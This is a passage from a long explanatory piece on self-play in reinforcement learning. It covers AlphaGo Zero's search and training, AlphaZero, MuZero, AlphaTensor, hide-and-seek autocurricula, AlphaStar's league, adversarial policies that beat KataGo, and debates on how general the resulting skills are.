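- C: 0 + 0.1 × 1/1 = 0.1

so the search tries B. B returns a good value and keeps the highest score for the next six simulations. By then the bonus for A has grown enough to earn it a second look, after which the search goes back to B. After ten simulations it has visited A twice, B eight times and C never. Dividing by ten gives new move probabilities, π, of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The network had preferred A by two to one, and the search now prefers B by four to one. In a real search the values also change as the tree gets deeper, but the principle is the same.

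The program picks a move according to π, then runs a new search for the other side, and repeats this until the game ends. For the first 30 moves it chooses at random in proportion to the visits, and at the start of every search it adds random noise to the network's probabilities. The noise provides some of the variety that dice provide in backgammon. A fixed rule scores the finished game. Every position then goes into the training data with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

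Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference between z and v penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gave the example position a value of 0.1 and the player won, this term of the loss is 0.81. The logarithm term penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search favoured. It is about 1.07 in the example, and would fall to 0.50, the minimum for that target, if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. The last term keeps the weights small so that the network doesn't simply memorise its training games.

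After training, the network proposes B immediately, so the next search can spend its simulations on what happens after B. Reinforcement learning researchers call a procedure that turns a policy into a better one *policy improvement*. AlphaGo Zero used search for this and then trained the network to reproduce the result without searching. At regular intervals, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55%. The best network generated the training games by playing against itself, so the two sides were always equally strong.

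### Results

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. In the match, AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) and its opponent used 48. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then compared all the versions in a tournament with five seconds per move. They rated them on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

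| Program | Human games in training | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | Yes, at the start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | No | Not reported | 3,055 |

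Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. It was stronger than the self-taught player at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. On games from that server, it chose the human move about 60% of the time. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Predicting experts' moves is a different skill from beating them, and a network that only imitates experts cannot correct their mistakes.

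That comparison puts human data at a slight disadvantage, because the imitating network never got a chance to improve through self-play. AlphaGo Master started from human games and then improved through self-play, using the same learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. The result shows that a program could become the strongest Go player in the world without human games. It doesn't show that human games did any harm, because Master also retained some hand-made descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions.

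AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours it played for captures like a human beginner, and after 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups survive. It found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations nobody had seen. It learned about ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn early about these long chains of forced captures, which can run across the whole board. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson later debated what the speed of this learning implied about how suddenly AI might advance.

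### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in late 2017, applied almost the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. As in Go, some discoveries were temporary. Leibo and colleagues note that some chess openings AlphaZero played often in the middle of training had disappeared by the end, presumably because it had found something better.

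Both programs needed the exact rules of the game during search, because looking ahead requires knowing the position after each move. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) instead learned to predict the consequences of moves. One part of its network converts the current position into a list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers change after a move and what reward follows. A third part uses the numbers to estimate move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The network is trained only to predict results, rewards and search probabilities, so the numbers don't have to represent stones or pieces. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games.

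DeepMind removed the rules from MuZero's planning, but the program still learned from millions of games that followed them. The real game determined which moves were legal in the actual position, what happened when MuZero made one, and who won.

### Dividing the credit

Self-play accounts for only part of this, because at least four things contributed: an opponent of matching strength, a search that improves on the current policy, an exact simulator that needs only computing time, and an unambiguous score.

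Playing against a copy of itself keeps a program's results informative. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every game whatever they tried, so the results would not show which of their moves were better. Against a random player, a learner would soon win every game and have the same problem. Playing a copy avoids both extremes, and nobody has to adjust the difficulty. Silver and colleagues did not train a version of AlphaGo Zero against a fixed opponent, so the backgammon experiment remains the more direct evidence on this point. A known weakness of self-play is that a program can become too specialised in beating its current self. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, recommends keeping past versions as additional opponents. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly even though it always played against its best version so far.

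The effect of search is the most clearly measured. Without search, the final AlphaGo Zero network rated 3,055, 2,130 points lower than with it and slightly below AlphaGo Fan. This gap measures how much search helps during a game, but its contribution to training is harder to isolate. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, gives an example in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode. Two equal players play 100 games of 300 moves, and one of them wins 51 because of a single improved move. A method that reinforces whatever the winner did would reinforce thousands of moves that made no difference along with the one that did. Search instead gives the network a separate target for every move, including the loser's moves.

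*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that the improvement depends on the value estimates being accurate enough. Jang explains that if programs always resign lost games early, the training data may come to contain too few finished positions, and the network stops evaluating them accurately. The errors then spread back through the search tree, and the search can choose worse moves than the network would have without it. He suggests playing some games, perhaps 10%, to the end. Deep search also wasn't necessary in every game, since early versions of TD-Gammon learned backgammon without it.

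AlphaGo Zero's search also includes some self-play, because the program uses its own network to choose the opponent's replies when it looks ahead. An experiment that removed the search would therefore remove some of the self-play as well.

The simulator made this much practice possible. If the games in the three-day run averaged 200 moves, the program examined more than 1.5 trillion continuations, and it knew exactly what each move would do. Tesauro identified this advantage of games in 1995. A program that trades shares may have only a fixed amount of past data to learn from, and a robot has to deal with physical objects, but a board game can generate as much experience as the computer has time for. MuZero shows that a learned model can replace the exact one inside the search, though it still needed an enormous number of real games to learn that model.

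Human Go players usually stop when they agree on who owns which areas of the board, and they settle disputes by playing on. A program in training can't rely on such agreement, so AlphaGo Zero used the *Tromp-Taylor rules*, which let a computer score any final position, however unfinished it looks. At the beginning of training, this score is the only useful information in the system. The network's evaluations are random and the search that relies on them is no better, so the network first learns which nearly finished positions tend to win. Accurate judgments then spread to earlier positions. Search and self-play could not have started this process if the program had also had to guess who won.

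### Does the method need an opponent?

One-player tasks can test this because they keep the search, the simulator and the score but have no rival. The AlphaGo Zero paper mentions an early example in Tetris, where a related method achieved the best results of its time. That method also alternated between evaluating a policy and improving it through simulated play. MuZero's results on Atari games are stronger evidence, because the same program also mastered Go and most of the Atari games pit a single player against fixed software.

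DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) applied the approach to an open problem in mathematics, which is how to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The usual method needs eight for two 2×2 matrices, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. AlphaTensor treats the search for such methods as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the whole calculation, and each move subtracts a simple pattern that corresponds to one multiplication. The game ends when only zeros are left, and each move loses a point, so a higher score means a method with fewer multiplications. Using a search and network adapted from AlphaZero, AlphaTensor found a method for 4×4 matrices that needs 47 multiplications in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, down from 49 for the best method known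 before.

So the loop of search and training works without an opponent, but something else has to provide problems at a suitable level. AlphaTensor's developers did part of this themselves. A random player would almost never reduce a large block of numbers to zero, so it would rarely have a success to learn from. The developers therefore made solved examples by adding together simple patterns chosen at random, and trained the network to recover the patterns from the total. They could make as many of these examples as they needed, and the examples served much the same purpose as the human games used to train the first AlphaGo.

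The two kinds of task are also scored differently. A win at Go is relative to the opponent, so the standard rises automatically as a self-playing program improves. AlphaTensor's score is absolute, so a program that has found the shortest solution can't improve its score further. But the problem stayed demanding, unlike Go without White, because nobody knew how short the solutions could be.

### What people supplied

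In Go, self-play replaced human examples but not the rest of the human contribution, which Silver and colleagues list. The developers gave AlphaGo Zero the scoring method and perfect knowledge of the rules, including which moves are legal and when the game ends, and it used the rules throughout its search. Its network was designed for a 19 × 19 grid, with a structure borrowed from image recognition. Training also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so every position could serve as eight examples. The developers tuned the search settings on a preliminary run and chose the goal of winning at Go.

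The rules and a way to score the result are very little compared with the Go knowledge that earlier programmers had tried to write down, but a developer would lack both for many tasks outside games. Nobody has a complete rule book for running a company, or a formula that scores the result as reliably as counting territory does in Go.

The skill also did not transfer to other games. AlphaZero used one learning method for three board games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the Go network could not play chess. The method carried over, as did people's knowledge of how to apply it. Jang did find useful transfer between versions of Go, since a network that learns to evaluate positions on a small 9 × 9 board gets a head start on the full board. The skill had gaps even within Go, where players later found odd strategies that beat strong programs trained this way.

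### What the method costs now

Training AlphaGo Zero took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, far more than any other AI system of the time. In 2020 the open-source program KataGo cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of about 40. Jang spent around $4,000 on exploratory work and $3,000 on his final training run, and AI coding tools did much of the programming that had once required a team.

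Jang's figure is not quite the cost of repeating AlphaGo Zero, because he trained his program against KataGo, a very strong opponent, from the start. When the episode was recorded, he was still checking whether he could get the same result starting from random play. He thinks access to strong opponents mattered far more than the details of the network. This also qualifies the backgammon result. A fixed strong opponent teaches a beginner very little, but it can be an excellent shortcut for a program that already plays well, which is why Jang advises starting from expert games.

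Language models do not train with search as Go programs did. Developers usually have a model write out a complete answer, check whether it is right, and reinforce everything in the answer if it is. This is close to the wasteful method in Jang's example of the 51 wins. In Go, search works better than this for two reasons. A position has at most 361 points to play on, so the search can return to the same move many times and compare it with the others. A network can also evaluate a half-finished game fairly well, so the search does not have to play every line to the end.

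Neither holds for ordinary language. A model will almost never produce the same line of thought twice, so the visit counts in the selection formula would stay at zero or one and do almost nothing to guide the search. A half-finished argument is also much harder to evaluate than a half-finished game of Go. Jang suspects that such a search might favour obvious, correct statements that bring the solution no closer. He does not rule out that some form of look-ahead will return, and he finds mathematics more promising than, say, a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often tell that one path has failed, go back and try another.

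## How learners create tasks for one another, and when this stops

In Go, self-play supplied opponents of the right strength for a game that people had already designed. Leibo and colleagues think that learners who keep adapting to one another can also generate new problems, in an order nobody planned, and that evolution worked this way. For example, early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which allowed organisms that depend on oxygen to evolve.

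### Exploration by exploitation

A reinforcement learner usually has to choose between *exploiting*, which means repeating whatever has earned the most reward so far, and *exploring*, which means trying something that will probably earn less but might turn out better. In a fixed world, a learner that only exploits settles on the first decent habit it finds. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that reinforcement learners in small, unchanging worlds end up repeating the same actions in the same situations, so they produce no new data to learn from.

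Rivals can push a learner out of such a habit. Suppose an agent earns 10 points by foraging at the river and 6 on the hill, so it always goes to the river. Then a rival learns to get there first, and the agent earns only 4 there. An agent that follows the reward will now move to the hill and learn to forage there, although it never chose to experiment. Leibo and colleagues call this *exploration by exploitation*. They define a *challenge* as a change in how well one policy does compared with others, and an *autocurriculum* as a sequence of challenges that the learners generate themselves.

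Moving to the hill is a strategic choice, but the agent also needs the skill to carry it out, which may take thousands of small movements. A new strategy in a physical game may require an ability that neither player had before, so one player's change of strategy can teach the other a lot. Switching from rock to paper in rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, takes no skill.

Leibo and colleagues hope that autocurricula will solve the "problem problem", the work of inventing environments by hand. When they wrote in 2019, researchers were training agents in virtual mazes, on rough terrain and on tests borrowed from psychology. Rivals that adapt to one another might create many problems within one world, though somebody would still have to build that world.

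Challenges can also come from inside a group. When herders share a pasture, each gains by adding an animal that eats everyone's grass, so together they ruin the pasture. No herder can prevent this alone, but the group can agree to punish overgrazing. But punishing people takes effort, and each herder would rather leave it to someone else, so the group then has to get its members to enforce the rule. Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving one such dilemma generally creates another, which would make holding a group together an autocurriculum. They cite simulations from 2018 in which some agents learned to punish those who took too much from a shared resource. Competition between groups can help sustain cooperation, because an ant colony whose members cooperate tends to beat one whose members don't.

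### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, describes the best-known experiment on autocurricula. Two teams of one to three agents each played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms that changed from game to game. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

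A game, or *episode*, lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider earned +1 per step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents also lost reward for going too far outside the arena, but they earned none for touching a box or a ramp. They trained by self-play and went through six stages.

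| Strategy | What the agents did | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Seekers chased and hiders ran away | Start of training |
| Forts | Hiders moved boxes together or against walls and locked them | About 25 million |
| Ramps | Seekers used ramps to climb into the forts | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there | About 110 million |
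| Box surfing | Seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders locked every box before building | Later in the same runs |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, so box surfing surprised them. It was possible only because the simulation let agents push themselves along even with their feet off the ground. Hiders also learned to divide the work, often fetching one box each. Surf defence only partly worked. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

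The amount of computation mattered. The standard version took 34 hours and 132 million episodes to reach ramp defence when timed separately, and versions that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached it. The developers also helped the agents during training with a second network that estimated future rewards and could see the whole arena. When this network was limited to what the agent itself could see, the agents never got beyond using ramps with the same amount of computation.

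Baker and colleagues compared this with *intrinsic motivation*, in which an agent is rewarded for novelty. Their main version counted how often an agent had been in each state of the world and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. When the count covered only the boxes' positions, the agents moved around and shifted boxes a lot. When it also covered the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less, presumably because there were easier ways to reach a new state. A more advanced curiosity method did slightly better. So someone had to choose which kinds of novelty to reward, while in hide-and-seek the opponents gave agents a reason to move boxes. However, the comparison measures only movement, and an agent can push boxes around without learning anything useful.

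A better test is whether the skills transfer. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five single-player tasks with the same kinds of objects, then compared their results with those of agents that started from scratch and agents that started from curiosity training.

| Task | Result for agents from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Remember how many boxes slid behind each wall | Slightly worse than agents from curiosity training |
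| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Work out the order in which four boxes can be locked, and lock them | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is rather damaging because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. An appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also reports tests of agents from each of the six stages. Agents from later stages did better at finding the box and returning, and those from the last stage did about 20% better than those from the first. But in the two building tasks, agents from the chasing stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the rest. Agents from the chasing stage were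 the best at counting, and those from later stages were worse. Baker and colleagues think the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the arena, but that their building skills were too closely tied to the game to be reused elsewhere.

### Boxes, walls and rivals

The agents had a reason to use tools because they had rivals. A hider alone in the arena would have earned full reward without moving. But the strategies depended on the objects and the physics. The ramp defence required ramps, and agents could surf on boxes only because of an odd rule about movement.

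Baker and colleagues kept the competition between hiders and seekers but changed the environment. With random walls, both the larger teams and a single hider and seeker went through all six stages. Without walls, the larger teams reached only four stages and the single pair only two, in which the hider ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Changing the goal also changed the strategies. In one variant, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes.

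These variations show how much the world contributed. They don't show whether the rivals had to keep learning, because in all of them both sides did. A proper control would keep the arena the same and train three groups of hiders:

- against seekers frozen at the chasing stage
- against saved seekers from an earlier run, introduced in their original order on a fixed schedule
- against seekers that learn as usual.

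If hiders facing frozen seekers learned to build forts but nothing further, while those facing saved or live seekers also learned to lock up ramps and boxes, that would confirm that the opposition has to get harder for hiders to keep learning. Comparing saved and live seekers would then show whether the opposition also has to respond to the particular hiders it faces. If saved seekers worked equally well, a fixed curriculum would be enough once someone had found it, and live rivals would mainly be useful for finding it.

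The series of strategies also ended after six stages, and Baker and colleagues think this arena probably allows no further ones. An autocurriculum can run out of new strategies, as happened almost at once in the coin-guessing game, or its strategies can keep changing forever without improving.

### Going round in circles

The simplest example is a program that learns rock-paper-scissors, with each new version trained to beat the one before. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. The training record looks perfect because each version beats its predecessor in every game, even though version 3 loses to version 1 and version 4 is identical to version 1.

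One remedy is to train each version against all earlier ones. After rock and paper, the next version would score an average of +1/2 by playing paper, 0 by playing scissors and −1/2 by playing rock, so it plays paper again. Now paper and scissors would both score 1/3. If the program always switches when there is a tie, the first ten versions are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper. That is 40% rock and 30% each of the other two, which is close to the equal mixture that nobody can beat. The best reply to this mixture scores only 0.1 per game, while the best reply to the latest version alone scores 1. This method is called *fictitious play*, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, its mixture converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

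Most games are less extreme. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any game of this kind splits into a *transitive* part, in which better players beat worse ones, and a *cyclic* part, in which every advantage over one player comes with a disadvantage against another:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v, w)$$

Here φ(v, w) is how well player v does against player w, for instance v's chance of winning minus one half. The rating f(v) is v's average result against everyone, and c(v, w) is the cyclic part, which averages zero for every player. Suppose players A, B and C have ratings of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the cyclic part adds 0.3 to A's result against B, B's against C and C's against A.

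| Match | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part | Total | Chance that the first player wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 90% |
| B against C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 90% |
| A against C | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 40% |

A has the highest rating, but a program that starts as A and looks for something that beats A will become C, the weakest of the three. If the cycle's strength were only 0.1, A would beat both of the others, and self-play would find A and stay there. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that self-play depends on the assumption that beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones, which holds only if the cyclic part is small enough.

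In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture the games people play as spinning tops, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles at each skill level. There are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many ways to be mediocre. Cycles in the middle can be very long, and they prove that Go contains one of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their proof, each player first places stones on its own half of the board to encode an identity number, and the two then win or lose according to an agreed list of who beats whom. Nobody plays like this, so the proof shows what the rules allow but is weak evidence about what a learner will encounter.

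They also sampled about 1,000 computer players for each of several real games and simulated training with populations of different sizes. At every step, a new player that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a certain size, which differed between games, training nearly always reached the strongest player. The population has to be large enough to cover the different styles at its level, so that a new player can't succeed by countering just one of them. A single player was enough in a purely transitive game, but training failed at every population size in a purely cyclic one.

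Leibo and colleagues think cultural memory may similarly explain why humans accumulated innovations and other apes did not, even though both have rivals. Human culture preserves knowledge for an exceptionally long time, so people don't have to keep rediscovering what their ancestors knew.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind built such a population for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Every army has a weakness that another can exploit, so cycles are a serious problem. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, trained in a *league* with three kinds of agent.

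*Main agents* are meant to become good at the game. They play 35% of their games in self-play and most of the rest against past members of the league, favouring those that still beat them. *Main exploiters* play only to find weaknesses in the main agents, which the main agents then have to fix. *League exploiters* look for strategies that no member of the league can handle. The exploiters don't have to be good all-round players, and they regularly restart from a network that imitates people so that they find different weaknesses each time.

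The league chooses each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. If p = 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. A struggling agent would learn little from losing constantly, so the league uses x(1 − x) for it instead. The evenly matched opponent of these three then gets half of the games.

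The final league trained 12 agents at the same time for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league for human players, and ranked above 99.8% of them. In a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up, main agents that trained without exploiters had an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters too raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of the main agents without exploiters, but they forgot more of what they had learned. They won an average of 46% of their games against their most difficult past version, compared with about 70% for agents trained by methods that kept playing old versions.

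The league still relied on human examples. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games, and throughout training the developers penalised it for straying too far from human play. Without any human data, its rating in the smaller experiment was 149, below that of the game's "very easy" computer opponent. A beginner who builds aircraft but can't fly them does worse than one who sticks to ground troops, so a learner starting from nothing is unlikely to find out what aircraft can do. The league also takes a long time to train. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later attempt to reproduce it, reports that a single training period for the exploiters took more than 10 days.

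### The hole in KataGo's game

Go should be a favourable case for self-play, because Czarnecki and colleagues' picture suggests that cycles matter less as players get stronger, and Go programs are far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest public Go program. They trained an *adversary* against frozen copies of KataGo, so that it would learn to beat KataGo in particular rather than to play Go well. The adversary first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

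The adversary first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, when the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked only if KataGo searched very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by hand and trained a new adversary, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

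The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, and then captures the whole ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned to use the same strategy without a computer, and it also works against other superhuman Go programs. Yet the adversary loses to most amateurs. This makes a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

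Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that cycles fade at high levels of skill. Another reading is that a program with this weakness had never reached the high-skill end of the spinning top. Either way, millions of games of self-play against an equally strong copy did not reveal a weakness that people can understand and exploit.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but new adversaries still beat it. One won 91% of its games against a network from December 2023 with an entirely different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Another used a larger ring and won 56% against the network from May 2024, even when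 KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues then set up an arms race. For nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest adversary, and the adversary trained until it could beat the new KataGo or reached its computing limit. KataGo became very good at beating the adversaries it had met. But another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation, won 81% of its games against KataGo at a moderate search setting. It again used a ring, in a shape that a human would find no harder to handle. More search made KataGo harder to beat, so the arms race gave it some protection.

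The third defence, a different type of neural network, also lost to the ring strategy. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play itself is a likely cause. When both copies of a network rate rings as ineffective, neither builds them, so their games never test that mistaken evaluation. AlphaStar's exploiters are designed to find this kind of weakness, but the nine rounds suggest that adding exploiters doesn't guarantee a general solution, since KataGo mostly learned to handle the particular rings it was shown.

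### Partners who know only themselves

Self-play has a different problem in cooperative games. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. An agent that trains with copies of itself may learn always to keep left, and another may learn always to keep right. Each always passes its own copies safely, but the two collide when they meet, and either collides with a person who has the other habit. Unlike in Go, where a perfect strategy is safe against anyone, the best action in a cooperative game depends on what the partner expects, and practice with a copy gives no information about other partners.

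Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Self-play agents scored highly with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents that practised with a model of human players did better with people. In 2021, DeepMind researchers trained an agent that worked well with people without using human data. It practised with many different partners, including versions saved early in their training, when they were still unskilled. AlphaStar's league used much the same remedy, but varied the opponents.

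Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, mixes cooperation with competition. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta concluded in 2022 that self-play alone was not enough to play it well with people. Their program used self-play but also stayed close to a policy that imitates human players. It had the highest rating in a 200-game tournament without negotiation that included 62 human participants. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that a related program added a language model for negotiating and played the full game at a human level.

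### How general are the skills?

In the 2025 interview, Sutskever objected that competitive self-play trains too narrow a set of skills. He had been more hopeful in a 2018 lecture at MIT, where he speculated that a society of competing agents would develop language, negotiation and an understanding of other minds. These overlap a good deal with the skills he named in 2025, so he seems to have changed his mind about how far such skills can take an AI system. He also said in 2025 that self-play continues in other forms, such as debates between models, and that competing agents have a reason to try different approaches to the same problem.

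Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had already accepted part of this objection, since they cite the spinning top as evidence that two-player competition runs out of new strategies. They propose a richer social life as the solution. For example, when a successful population grows, crowding forces some of its members to find other ways of living, and larger organisations can reward their members for cooperating. But they see limits to this too. If copying is easy and inventing is hard, too few individuals will invent anything. Members of tightly organised groups also tend to become simpler, as workers in insect colonies have.

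The experiments with games mostly support Sutskever. Go programs can't play chess, and the hide-and-seek agents did no better than beginners at building a shelter in a new task. A language model is different because it has a great deal of knowledge before it starts to play, and it can use the same kind of written reasoning for a game and a mathematics problem.

In 2025, Bo Liu and colleagues tested this with SPIRAL, a method in which a language model plays simple text games against itself. They trained a model with four billion parameters on Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Its scores rose by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, although it had practised on neither. It improved more than it did when trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. Self-play also transferred better than training against fixed opponents, a comparison missing from the hide-and-seek experiment.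 Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits useful in both settings, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

Kuhn poker contains almost no mathematics, so the game can't have taught the model much of what it needed for the tests. It more likely trained the model to use what it had already learned from human text. The gain was also much smaller, about 2%, for a model already trained to reason well.

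## What one learner gains from many environments

The model that improved by playing Kuhn poker against itself had already learned most of what it knew from text, without an opponent. So opponents may matter less than the range of situations a learner must handle. If so, a system that trains alone could become generally capable, as long as its environments vary enough and contain enough structure to learn.

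### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is that few environments lead a learner to general intelligence, while the more optimistic *easy paths hypothesis* is that many do. Whether an environment does so depends on how much better a general intelligence would do in it than a narrow system, and on whether small improvements lead to general intelligence, because training changes a network a little at a time. The best possible player of some game might be a general reasoner, but each small change that raises the score may just add another trick for that game. The hard paths hypothesis could therefore be true even if general intelligence were the best policy in most environments.

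Ngo's main argument for hard paths comes from the history of AI. Researchers expected chess to require much more general intelligence than it did, and later made the same mistake with Go and StarCraft. Each time, training produced a program that was useless outside its game. Neural networks learn exactly what the feedback rewards, and large ones can memorise even random feedback. Ngo thinks anyone who now proposes tasks to produce general intelligence should explain why earlier researchers were wrong to expect the same of theirs.

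One commenter objected that environments were not what held the field back. Researchers already had programs that implemented the rules of Go, and they had plenty of Atari games that their agents still couldn't play. Ngo conceded that environments might not be a bottleneck in 2020, but he was mainly thinking about the coming decades. He suggested imagining that researchers suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they wouldn't know what to train on, he argued, environments will eventually become the bottleneck.

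The discussion also turned to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued that GPT-3 had learned many human-like concepts from text and was limited by its architecture, not its environment. Ngo doubted that GPT-3 could reason. He considered its success with language the same type of evidence as Deep Blue's success at chess, though significantly weaker. But he agreed that GPT-3 was a reason to think the environment mattered less than he had believed.

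Later progress partly supports both of them. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that RL on problems with checkable answers makes language models much better at reasoning. R1's architecture was broadly the same as GPT-3's, so the new training tasks did matter. But those tasks were largely ordinary mathematics and programming problems, and nobody had to recreate anything like the human ancestral environment.

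### New levels, new games, new rules

In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo explained why variety should help. A system that works in a narrow domain can memorise rules of thumb, but that isn't enough for one that has to cope with many environments, learn from little data or pursue a goal over a long time.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, for the same number of steps, and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but much worse on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many of the games, a larger training set even improved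 scores on the training levels, although the agents had less practice on each one.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in most Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

A new level of a familiar game is a modest test, because the goal stays the same. DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), also varies the goal. A program generates a three-dimensional landscape with objects and gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. After training on about 700,000 games, the best agent earned reward in 95% of the test tasks, none of which it had practised. The remaining tasks were impossible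 for humans too. Earning reward was a low standard, because one moment in the right state during a two-minute game was enough. The agent could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that were unlike anything in its training.

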